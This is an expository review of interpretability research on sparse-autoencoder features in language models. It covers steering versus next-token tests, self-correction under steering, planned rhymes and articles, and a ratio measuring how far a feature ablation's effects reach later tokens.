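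They compared the two measures using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agreement varied with sparsity. Tau was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative for those with 520 or 820. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level.

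Wang and colleagues then selected features by a next-token measurement that is even simpler than the output score. They amplified each feature after a neutral opening and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

ΔC = log p_max(untouched) − log p_max(amplified)

ΔC is −1.10 if the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and +1.39 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The rule favours features with extreme values in either direction, regardless of which words are involved. A feature that replaced the most likely word with another of equal probability would score zero.

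The table gives average steering scores, again on a scale from 0 to 2. The second row comes from a separate comparison in which the team steered with only the most interpretable tenth of features.

| Features included | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Most interpretable 10% | 0.087 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
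| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both next-token rules beat the unselected features in every combination of model and SAE design. The paper reports that its own rule beats the output score by 52.52%, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two rules' gains over the unselected features. Dividing one rule's score by the other's gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations.

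Even these figures probably overstate how well the new rule works. Wang and colleagues formed several candidate sets from the ranking, steered with each, and kept the best set for each SAE. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the average even when the ranking is uninformative. They compared the rule with the output score using sets of the same size, but that doesn't remove the advantage unless they also picked the output score's best set from as many candidates. Arad and colleagues used fixed thresholds and random controls, so their study is better evidence that next-token effects predict the results of steering, even though the gains are smaller.

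The next-token test is also much faster than steering. An output score took about 6 seconds per feature on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours on two cards to evaluate 100 features by steering, or 9 to 14 minutes per feature. That is roughly a hundred times longer, though the hardware differs. A next-token measurement is a sensible first filter for someone who wants to shortlist from thousands of features, and on this evidence it is a better filter than whether a feature has a clear description.

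### From amplification to ablation

These results leave three gaps for anyone who wants to know whether a feature keeps the same role through an answer.

Steering acts at every step, so its effects on the output can accumulate. If steering raises the chance of mentioning hair from zero to 1% at each step, and the steps are independent, a next-token test would find almost no effect, yet the chance of at least one mention in 128 tokens would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. At 5% per step, a mention would be practically certain. A feature can therefore steer well even if it has little effect on any one prediction. Successful steering also doesn't show how steering only at step 1 would affect step 50, because the experimenter is still steering at step 50.

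The steering score is also a single number for the whole answer, so it doesn't show at which step a feature had its effect. One feature might introduce its concept in the opening sentence and have no further effect, while another adds its concept gradually throughout the answer. The judge could give both the same rating.

Finally, success with amplification doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. When the model answers a question about fractions, the hair feature is presumably at zero, so ablating it changes nothing, but amplifying it could still make the answer mention hair repeatedly. The output score also uses an intervention ten times as large as the strongest activation present, which is far outside the model's normal range. The effect of such a large intervention may not resemble the effect of removing a small contribution.

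A direct test would ablate many features, record each one's first-token KL, have a judge rate full answers with and without the feature, and correlate the KL with the change in rating. Both studies amplify features instead, and their main results compare averages over groups of features. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* comes closer in one respect, because it compares first-token and whole-answer feature combinations, but that comparison also measured steering.

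### When the model returns to the question

A large effect on early tokens can also overstate the effect on the whole answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model steered off topic sometimes detects the error in its text, writes that it is starting over and returns to the question while the steering is still applied. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

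The team gave five models 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and amplified a randomly chosen, unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. A language model judge divided each answer into attempts at each explicit restart and scored each attempt. The team set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt averaged 30 points out of 100, compared with about 88 to 92 for unsteered answers.

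In one example, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, about probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, which scored 0 points. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75, despite an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all answers. This rate of improvement was below 1% for the four smaller Llama and Gemma models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The behaviour is therefore rare, at least in the form the judge could detect. A model may also drift back to the topic without an explicit announcement. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge for such cases but did not use it for their main figures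 because it gave much higher scores than human raters did.

Such a recovery is consistent with the lower bound from the chain rule, because the steered and unsteered answers are still different texts. But a judged property such as relevance can fall and then recover, so the first-token KL gives no lower bound on how much that property changes.

The prompt can change how often the model recovers without much change to its first attempt. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, while the first attempt's score stayed similar. Recoveries were most common when the steering was slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering gave the model less to correct, and stronger steering made the text break down into repetition.

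### What triggers the recovery

The token route explains much of the restarting. McKenzie and colleagues took steered answers in which the model had corrected itself and gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of each to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model computed a new cache from this text, so only the tokens could carry the influence of the earlier steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched cases with steering still on. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful restart less likely.

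It is less clear why the answer stays on topic afterwards. For 447 episodes of self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three steered continuations. The score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 for the model's own text after it corrected itself. On-topic text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement. They suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary text does, or that the act of self-correction activates something further inside the model.

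Selection could explain part of the remainder. The paper counts an episode as resistance only if the later attempt scored better than the first. If the 447 episodes met that definition, the team had already screened the natural corrections for success but had not screened the continuations of the ordinary passages that way.

Other components can also compensate for an intervention within a single forward pass, but the recovery seen under steering happens over many generated tokens. It also depends on a visible error, and removing one feature seldom produces one as obvious as an answer about body positions. Restart rates under steering are therefore weak evidence of how often a model recovers from an ablation.

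### Removing features that affect the restart

An ablation in the same study is directly relevant to the limits of early measurements. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activation differed between answers paired with their own prompts and answers paired with the wrong prompts. They set all 26 to zero throughout steered generation, which makes this a sustained ablation.

| Measure on Llama-3.3-70B | Features intact | 26 features removed |
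|---|---|---|
| Score of first attempt (out of 100) | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Answers with a restart | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Answers with a restart that improved | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Removing the 26 features barely changed the first attempt but cut restarts by a quarter. Removing random features that fire about as often and as strongly did not have this effect. It left the share of improved answers at 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features cut successful recoveries by 30% to 45%, so the result doesn't depend on the prompts the team used to find them.

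The drop from 7.4% to 5.5% is about 93 answers out of nearly 4,900, which would be almost four standard errors if the answers were independent. The answers come from only 38 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the result on new prompts makes chance an unlikely explanation. About half of the features in the set were more active in off-topic text and half were less active, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated mechanism for monitoring errors.

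Scores from the first attempt alone would have suggested that these features hardly matter. But a first attempt can run to several sentences, and a next-token test might have detected a small change in the first token's distribution, which the study doesn't report. To find out when the features begin to matter, an experimenter would have to ablate them at separate steps, before and after the text goes off topic, and compare the effects on the same text.

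## Which features may come into play at later steps

In the steering study, removing 26 features barely changed the model's first attempt at an answer but made later restarts less common. Restarts are unusual, but a feature can also start to matter later, or matter differently, for more ordinary reasons. For example, when a model writes a sum digit by digit, each digit depends on different columns. The table lists five groups of candidates, each with a prediction that ablating features at separate steps could refute.

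| Group | Example | Prediction | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned words | A "rabbit" feature that is active before a line ending in "rabbit" | Removing it before the line begins changes the last word and some of the words before it | Causal evidence in some models and tasks, little or none in others |
| Response to new text | A feature for adding 8 and 6, in a sum that the model writes digit by digit | Removing it changes later digits but not the first | Conjecture |
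| Structure | A feature for an unclosed bracket | Removing it matters where the bracket could close and hardly anywhere else | Causal evidence for position in a line of verse, conjecture for brackets and lists |
| Ending | A feature that is active just before a line break | Removing it at the end makes the text run on | Causal evidence for lines of verse, conjecture for longer answers |
| Topic, language and style | A feature for French text | Removing it has a similar effect at every step | Causal evidence for language at a single step, conjecture for later steps |

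Researchers have tested planned words most thoroughly, mainly on rhymes and on the choice between "a" and "an".

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that suit it (backward planning). If a model improvises a rhyming line, it chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end.

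Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features and used it to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces a single output token. They then checked the graphs by intervening on the model itself.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. Features for the rhyming sound were active on the word "it". They activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

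The line break is the last token of the prompt, so the "rabbit" features are active in the forward pass of step 1, which produces "His". The rhyme comes about six tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues tested the connection in several ways:

- They suppressed or injected planned words at the line break, kept the second line as it was, and measured the probability of its last word. The effect was strong.
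- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, the only position where the planning features are active.
- They built a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. In this graph the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing them produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.
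- They let the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per intervention. Without the "rabbit" features it tended to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

To see how often this works, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote about the peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

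Both versions of the carrot couplet begin "His hunger was", so a test that checked only whether the top first token changed would have missed the changes to the last word and the structure of the line. Measuring the feature's role separately at every step would also miss this effect, because the feature is inactive after step 1 and its role at each later step is therefore zero by definition. It influences "like" and "rabbit" only through the keys and values stored at the line break. To detect this influence, an experimenter would have to ablate the feature at step 1 and measure the predictions at steps 4 and 7.

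The experiments also show one activation affecting two later words differently, making a comparison more likely in the middle of the line and a particular noun more likely at the end. The team measured the last word with the line unchanged, so the effect on "rabbit" cannot simply result from the model having written "like a".

These findings may not generalise, for several reasons. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. The 70% figure comes from injecting words, so it doesn't show how often the model relies on such a feature. Their suppression method also goes further than ablation, pushing a feature's activation below zero. Finally, they chose their case studies from the prompts where their analysis worked, which they estimate were about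 a quarter of those they tried.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen studied a much shorter plan. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write the article first, but the right article depends on the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The answers are 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an". Each prompt began with one completed example so that the model would continue in the same format.

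All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, while the largest also wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

To find features for the coming noun, the team selected those that were active at the last word of the prompt, "is", and either promoted the noun (or its first part) directly or had the noun in at least five of their ten most strongly activating texts. They then set all these features to zero in the examples that a model had answered correctly and measured the probability of the correct article.

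The ablation lowered that probability for nouns that take "an" and left it almost unchanged for nouns that take "a". In the reverse experiment, multiplying the features by five on examples a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely where it was correct, but did almost nothing for "a". Zeroing the same number of random active features occasionally did harm, and amplifying random features didn't help.

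This is probably because "a" is the more common article and the model writes it unless something favours "an". Removing the "accountant" feature takes away the reason for "an", whereas the model still correctly writes "a" by default when a "biologist" feature is removed.

Most of the "accountant" feature's effect on the choice of article passes through other features, including some that promote "an" specifically. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with the model's other features frozen at their original values, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. Ablation then did less harm, and amplification lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. These results are evidence against a simpler explanation that doesn't involve planning, in which the feature's decoder direction raises the score of "an" directly, as an accident of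 how the model represents the two words.

In this task, the role of the "accountant" feature could change between two neighbouring steps. It promotes "an" at step 1 and might promote "accountant" itself at step 2. The "biologist" feature would be an even better example, because removing it has almost no effect on the article but might have a large effect on the noun. Selecting features by their effect on the first token would exclude it.

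Hanna and Ameisen tested only half of this with their ablation, because they measured its effect on the article and not on the noun. In a separate experiment without ablation, they supplied the article and checked which noun followed. Models above 4 billion parameters gave the expected noun more than 80% of the time after the correct article. The best models still gave it 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong article, so the article doesn't fully determine the noun.

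The model may store the noun at step 1 and read it from the cache at step 2, or it may work the noun out again at step 2. The smallest models probably work it out again, since they have very few noun features active at step 1 but often give the right noun once they have the article. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could hold the article fixed and remove the noun's features at step 1 in one run and at step 2 in another. If only the step 1 ablation changes the noun, the model relies on the stored version.

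In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used steering to study both a planned noun and the "a" or "an" before it in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", they averaged the model's activations over questions that suggest each noun and took the difference between the averages. They then added 1.5 times that difference at a single token near the end of a new question. They measured how often the answer contained the intended noun and whether the balance of "a" and "an" shifted toward the article that noun takes. They report that the steering affects both the planned word and the words leading up to it.

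This still doesn't show what one feature does at each step. The difference between the averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions. The models also generated freely, so producing "an" would itself make "eye" more likely at the next step. The noun could change because of what the cache stores, because of the new article, or both. In the Haiku study, the team measured effects on two later words, but the features were active at only one position. None of these experiments removes the same feature at the article step in one run and at the noun step in another.

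The effect on articles extends to some other kinds of agreement. When the models had to write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 3 dogs", Hanna and Ameisen again found that ablation mainly hurt the less common case, "is". In Chinese, where a noun needs a matching measure word before it, they swapped the planned-noun features between ten sentences and got the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. They found almost no effect in either direction on the Spanish choice between "el" and "la", apparently because the models had few features active for the coming noun.

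### Where models improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features promoting "habit" that were active earlier in the text and, when suppressed there, changed both "habit" and the words leading up to it, but found none. The features for "habit" had a causal effect only at the last word. Before that, the relevant features responded to sounds and to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab".

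Their strict definition of planning would exclude a feature that changed the last word through the cache but left the earlier words alone. Still, the contrast with Haiku on the same prompt is striking, and it matters to anyone who relies on next-token tests. A planned-word feature is at least active at step 1, where an experimenter might notice it, but the "habit" features in Gemma begin to matter only several steps later. Improvisation is therefore an even stronger reason than planning to test later steps.

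On programming tasks, the same model sometimes met the criteria and sometimes did not, even between consecutive tokens. In one task it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which in Python means writing an index of 1. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. This is good evidence that the feature affects the comma, but weaker evidence that it has a lasting effect on "1", because there is nowhere to write "1" once the bracket has closed.

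*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared rhyming in other open models and also found that most of them don't use the line break as Haiku does. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with those from a line that ends in a different rhyme. If the model then finishes its own line with the new rhyme, the position must carry rhyme information that the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with five pairs of lines and 20 samples per pair.

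| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures come from replacing the activations at every layer. At the line break, no model other than Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7%. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme word better from the line break than from the next position, so the line break did contain information about the rhyme. But changing that information hardly affected what the models wrote, so their later steps must have obtained the rhyme from the first line's last word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy most of the rhyme information to the line break. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test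 used only five pairs of lines, but a gap between 67% and at most 7% is hard to attribute to chance.

Maar and colleagues nevertheless call planning universal in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. Their results are closer to Ma and Rui's than this claim suggests. Maar and colleagues steered at whichever position and layer worked best, including the last word of the first line, where Ma and Rui also found strong effects in most models. The two groups disagree mainly about whether reading a rhyme from that word counts as planning.

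They also disagree about the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had each model fill in the last word again. The new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words did favour the rhyme. But this unsteered test may overstate planning, because a first line about moonlight makes a second line about the night likely through topic alone.

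In their own study of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different rhyme. Qwen-3 14B switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%, and the words before the rhyme changed too. But while steering continued, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the new ones, so the new words didn't make the rhyme easier to reach. The model therefore showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

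In some couplets from the larger models, a feature for a specific word was active shortly before the word appeared, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Amplifying these features in fragments of children's stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase as well as the word. Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, included the word and adapted the text to it. So these models may plan short phrases, but they seldom plan a whole line.

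### Responding to what the model has written

Improvised rhymes belong to a wider group of features that become relevant only after the model has written part of its answer. Arithmetic gives the clearest predictions. Suppose a model adds 478 and 256 and writes 734 one digit at a time. It has a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 8 to one ending in 6:

- At step 1 it should have no effect, because the tens column carries into the hundreds whether or not the units do.
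- At step 2 it should supply the carry that turns 2 into 3.
- At step 3 it should promote the digit 4.

One feature would then have three different roles in a three-token answer, and a next-token test would detect none of them. An ablation could refute this prediction in two ways. Removing the feature at step 3 might leave the last digit unchanged, because the model computed the digit earlier and stored it in the cache. Or the feature might not be active at step 3, because the model uses a different feature for each digit.

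Lindsey and colleagues found features of roughly this kind in Haiku. For 36 + 59, one feature responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 and activated others for a sum ending in 5, while a parallel set estimated the size of the sum. But they traced the answer, 95, as a single output, so there was no later digit to examine. Sun's addition experiments also leave the question open, because they scored each answer as a whole and studied connections between components instead of features.

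Another example from Haiku suggests how a feature's role might change. When the model completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, the attribution graph showed that the features for 4 + 5 had two opposing effects. They promoted "9" as an output and activated features that used 9 as an intermediate result. If the model wrote out its working, the first effect would be needed when it wrote 9 and the second when it wrote 27. It is conjecture that the same features would be responsible at both steps.

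A model asked for the capitals of France and Japan might write "Paris and Tokyo". If a "Tokyo" feature becomes relevant only after the word "and", removing it at step 1 should change nothing, while removing it at the step that produces "Tokyo" should make that word less likely. If removing it at step 1 also affects "Tokyo" when "Paris and" is held fixed, the model had already begun to prepare the second fact. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. That example can't distinguish these cases because it involves two facts but only one appears in the output.

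### Keeping track of structure and stopping

A language model has to track open brackets when it writes code and its position when it writes a numbered list. A feature for an open bracket may stay active until the bracket closes, but ablating it should matter only at steps where the model could realistically close the bracket. In max(3, 5), those steps come after the 5 and perhaps after the 3, but not after the comma. If ablating the feature changed the predictions equally at every step between the brackets, the feature would probably be doing something other than tracking the bracket. Likewise, a feature for the third item in a list should matter most where the model writes the next number.

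These examples are conjecture, but Hanna and Ameisen provide causal evidence for a similar structure in the Qwen-3 couplets. They found "near end of line" features, which are most active two to four tokens before a line break. Amplifying these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. Sometimes the line rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features throughout the line reduced the larger models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed every time.

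As the model approaches the end of the second line, these features appear to make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme is. To check this, the team identified the five heads whose attention to that position fell most when they suppressed the features, and redirected that attention to the first token of the text. Rhyming accuracy fell again, though by 20 to 30 percentage points less than when they suppressed the features. Since the features normally become active only near the end of a line, a next-token test at the beginning would probably miss them.

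Hanna and Ameisen also studied features that are active immediately before a line break. Amplifying them two tokens into the second line made the line end early, and suppressing them after the rhyme made the model continue for much longer than normal. Suppressing them at the end of the first line, which is in the prompt, reduced the larger models' rhyming accuracy to below 20%, though the text remained fluent. At that position, the features help later attention heads find the word to rhyme with.

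A next-token test at the end of the first line would suggest that these features only signal a line break. They affect the rhyme many tokens later, through the cache. This is some of the best available evidence that a feature's effect on the next token can differ in kind from its effect on a later one, although the team tested whole groups of features and set them to negative values instead of zero.

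Features that end a line may differ from those that end a paragraph of explanation or a long chain of reasoning. If a model has general features for ending an answer, ablating them near the end should make answers longer, and ablating them for a single step in the middle should have no effect. The model could also plausibly stop because several features for completed content happen to be active together, in which case ablating any one of them would make little difference.

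### Features that stay active throughout

Some properties of an answer, such as its topic, language and formality, hardly change from one word to the next. The corresponding features seem likely to stay active and keep the same role. This is hard to check with ordinary SAEs, because many of their features fluctuate from token to token.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) changed the training to separate persistent features from local ones. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and the rest for low-level ones. An added term in the training objective favours high-level features whose activations are similar on neighbouring tokens of the same text and different on tokens from other texts. The low-level features don't have this constraint, and they reconstruct what the high-level features don't.

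The features divided roughly as intended. In tests on exam questions, the high-level features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the low-level features grouped them by part of speech. To measure persistence, the team took each feature that was active somewhere in a text, found its largest jump between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the model's activations, and averaged over features. On Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the low-level ones, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction was almost equally good, with 75% of the variance explained against 76%.

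The researchers chose the 20% share, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of a model's features are persistent. The similar reconstruction scores also show that the same activations can be divided into smoother or more erratic features with little loss in reconstruction quality. Whether a feature stays active during an answer therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

A feature may also stay active without continuing to affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, most of the leading features switched on and off at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later texts where they had no obvious relevance. They suggest that the model may retain earlier context. Even if it does, it may not use that context to predict the next word.

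In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. Although this compares prompts rather than steps, it shows that a feature can stay active while its importance changes.

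The same study contains the best causal evidence for a language feature. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for the original language with those for another at the last position of the prompt, which made the model give the opposite of "small" in the new language. They measured only one word of output, so the experiment shows an effect at step 1 but not whether it continues.

A feature's causal effect might weaken at later steps because the text generated so far can provide the same information. Suppose a user asks in English for an answer in French. At step 1 there is no French text to continue, so a feature that represents French may have to supply the language by itself. At step 20 the model can also rely on the nineteen French tokens it has already generated. Removing the feature at step 20 alone might then have little effect, even if its activation hasn't changed. The effect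 should also vary between neighbouring tokens, since the choice of language matters more at the start of a new word than in the middle of a date. Removing the feature at every step from step 1 could have a very different effect, because the answer might begin in English, and those words would then make more English likely.

Steering experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. Bhalla and colleagues steered with 30 features and found that their high-level features changed the content of a text while keeping it more coherent than features from other SAEs did. But they amplified each feature over the whole sequence, so the results don't show when the feature had its effect. To test for persistence, an experimenter would have to remove the feature one step at a time and compare the effects early and late in the same answer.

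## Measuring how far one ablation reaches

Testing a feature separately at every step takes many runs. It takes much less compute to remove the feature at a single position in a fixed text and record the KL divergence for the next token and every later one. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn ran this test on a whole SAE to find features that matter more for later tokens than for the next one.

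### A ratio of later to immediate effects

The model processes the same text twice, once normally and once with the feature set to zero at one position. Because the text is fixed, each forward pass gives the predictions at every position, so the test needs no more passes than a next-token test. Since both runs use the same tokens, the ablation can affect later predictions only through the cache.

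Let D₁ be the KL divergence for the token immediately after the ablated position, D₂ for the token after that, and so on up to Dₘ. Rofin and colleagues define a ratio, Q, of the later effects to the immediate one:

Q = (D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₘ) / D₁

If Q is 0, removing the feature affects only the next token. If Q is 1, the later effects together equal the immediate one. The total effect on the text is D₁ × (1 + Q), so a next-token test measures 1/(1 + Q) of the total. That fraction is 80% when Q is 0.25 and 10% when Q is 9.

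Invented figures for one feature in two texts show how sensitive the ratio is:

| | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Second text | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 200 |

The later effects are the same in both texts, but the immediate effect is tiny in the second, as it would be if the next token were almost certain with or without the feature. The two ratios average 100.5, but adding the effects across both texts before dividing gives about 2. Rofin and colleagues average the ratios, so a single text with a very predictable next token can give a feature a very large Q.

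Immediate effects can be this small. When Liu and Deng zeroed single features, the median next-token KL ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 nats for features that favour a recognisable group of words, depending on the model and layer. For the comparison features, it ranged from 0.0001 to 0.005 nats. If the later effects totalled 0.05 nats, Q would be 0.13 for an immediate effect of 0.38 nats and 500 for one of 0.0001 nats.

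### Fourteen thousand features in Gemma

Rofin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection. The SAE has 16,384 features for the residual stream at layer 15. About ten of the model's 26 layers come after layer 15 and can carry an effect to later positions.

The texts came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features with the passages that activate them most. For each feature, the team found the token where its activation peaked, kept the ten tokens after it, and discarded passages that were too similar. They then set the feature to zero at the peak, computed Q, and averaged it over the passages. They dropped features whose removal had an average total effect below 0.05 nats, which left 14,565 features.

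The table gives some of the lowest and highest values, with two ordinary features in the middle. The descriptions are shortened from Neuronpedia's, which a language model wrote.

| What the feature responds to | Q |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| French pronouns | 0.006 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Standards and standardisation | 0.125 |
| Poverty and marginalised communities | 0.663 |
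| Colons and other punctuation | 757 |
| Software licences and permissions | 1,854 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |

The low value for "An" makes sense because the article restricts how the next word can begin, and once that word is in the text, the feature has little left to affect.

The distribution of Q peaks roughly between 0.1 and 1.1. For a feature in this range, a next-token test would measure about half to nine tenths of the effect on these short texts. Even at a Q of 1.1, the effect on each of the nine later tokens averages only 12% of the immediate effect.

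Features for code and formal structure are over-represented at both extremes of Q. To test this, the team had a language model use the features' descriptions to separate formal features (those related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure) from the rest. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to Q in each group, which assumes that the logarithm of Q follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm was 1.63 ± 0.03 for the formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides Q by about 5.1 and 3.4 respectively. If the two curves had the same centre, about 14% of formal features would be as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the others.

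Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires the model to prepare results for later use, such as when it tracks a program's structure. This could explain the very high values of Q but not the very low ones. Differences in how predictable the tokens are could explain both. Code mixes tokens that the syntax nearly forces with tokens that are a free choice, such as a new variable name. If a feature peaks just before a forced token, D₁ is close to zero and Q is very high. If it peaks just before a free choice and boilerplate follows, D₁ is large and Q is very low. An experimenter could check this by comparing features only on texts where the unablated model is about equally uncertain of the next token.

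In a second experiment, which did not rely on the descriptions, the team steered the model with each feature at every token and sampled 64 texts of 20 tokens. Steering with high-Q features produced more code and punctuation than average, but steering with low-Q features did not. This confirms that high-Q features are connected with code, but it doesn't explain why, since they would also occur in code under the predictability account.

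How the team removed the features may also have affected the results. The main text describes subtracting the feature's direction from the residual stream, but the appendix describes replacing the whole vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the feature. If the comparison run kept the original vector, every D also includes the SAE's reconstruction error. This would push the features' Q values closer together, because all the removals would share part of the same disturbance. It would also help explain why 89% of the features passed the 0.05-nat threshold, even though many of the removals Liu and Deng measured had far smaller immediate effects.

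### Why training on next tokens produces delayed effects

It may seem odd that a model trained only to predict the next token has features that matter mainly for later ones. The explanation lies in how training adjusts the model's parameters. After each batch of text, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to improve the predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate this gradient by position. Let ℓⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to the parameters as the model uses them at position i. Then

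∇L = Σᵢ ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The first sum rewards a position for computing whatever improves its own prediction, which Rofin and colleagues call direct learning. Because later positions can attend to it, the second sum rewards it for computing whatever improves their predictions. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues add a third source, circuit sharing. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so learning to compute a feature at positions where it is useful also leads the model to compute it where it isn't.

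They tested these ideas on a small artificial task. Each text began with ten random tokens, and every later token was the one that had most often followed "A" in the first ten. To solve the task, a model can record at each position whether the previous token was "A" and combine these records later. The records don't help predict the first ten tokens, because those are random. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first token after the random part was 99%. It fell to 76% when the team blocked pre-caching by preventing later losses from adjusting what earlier positions compute. With separate parameters for the two halves, which blocks circuit sharing between them, accuracy was 100%.

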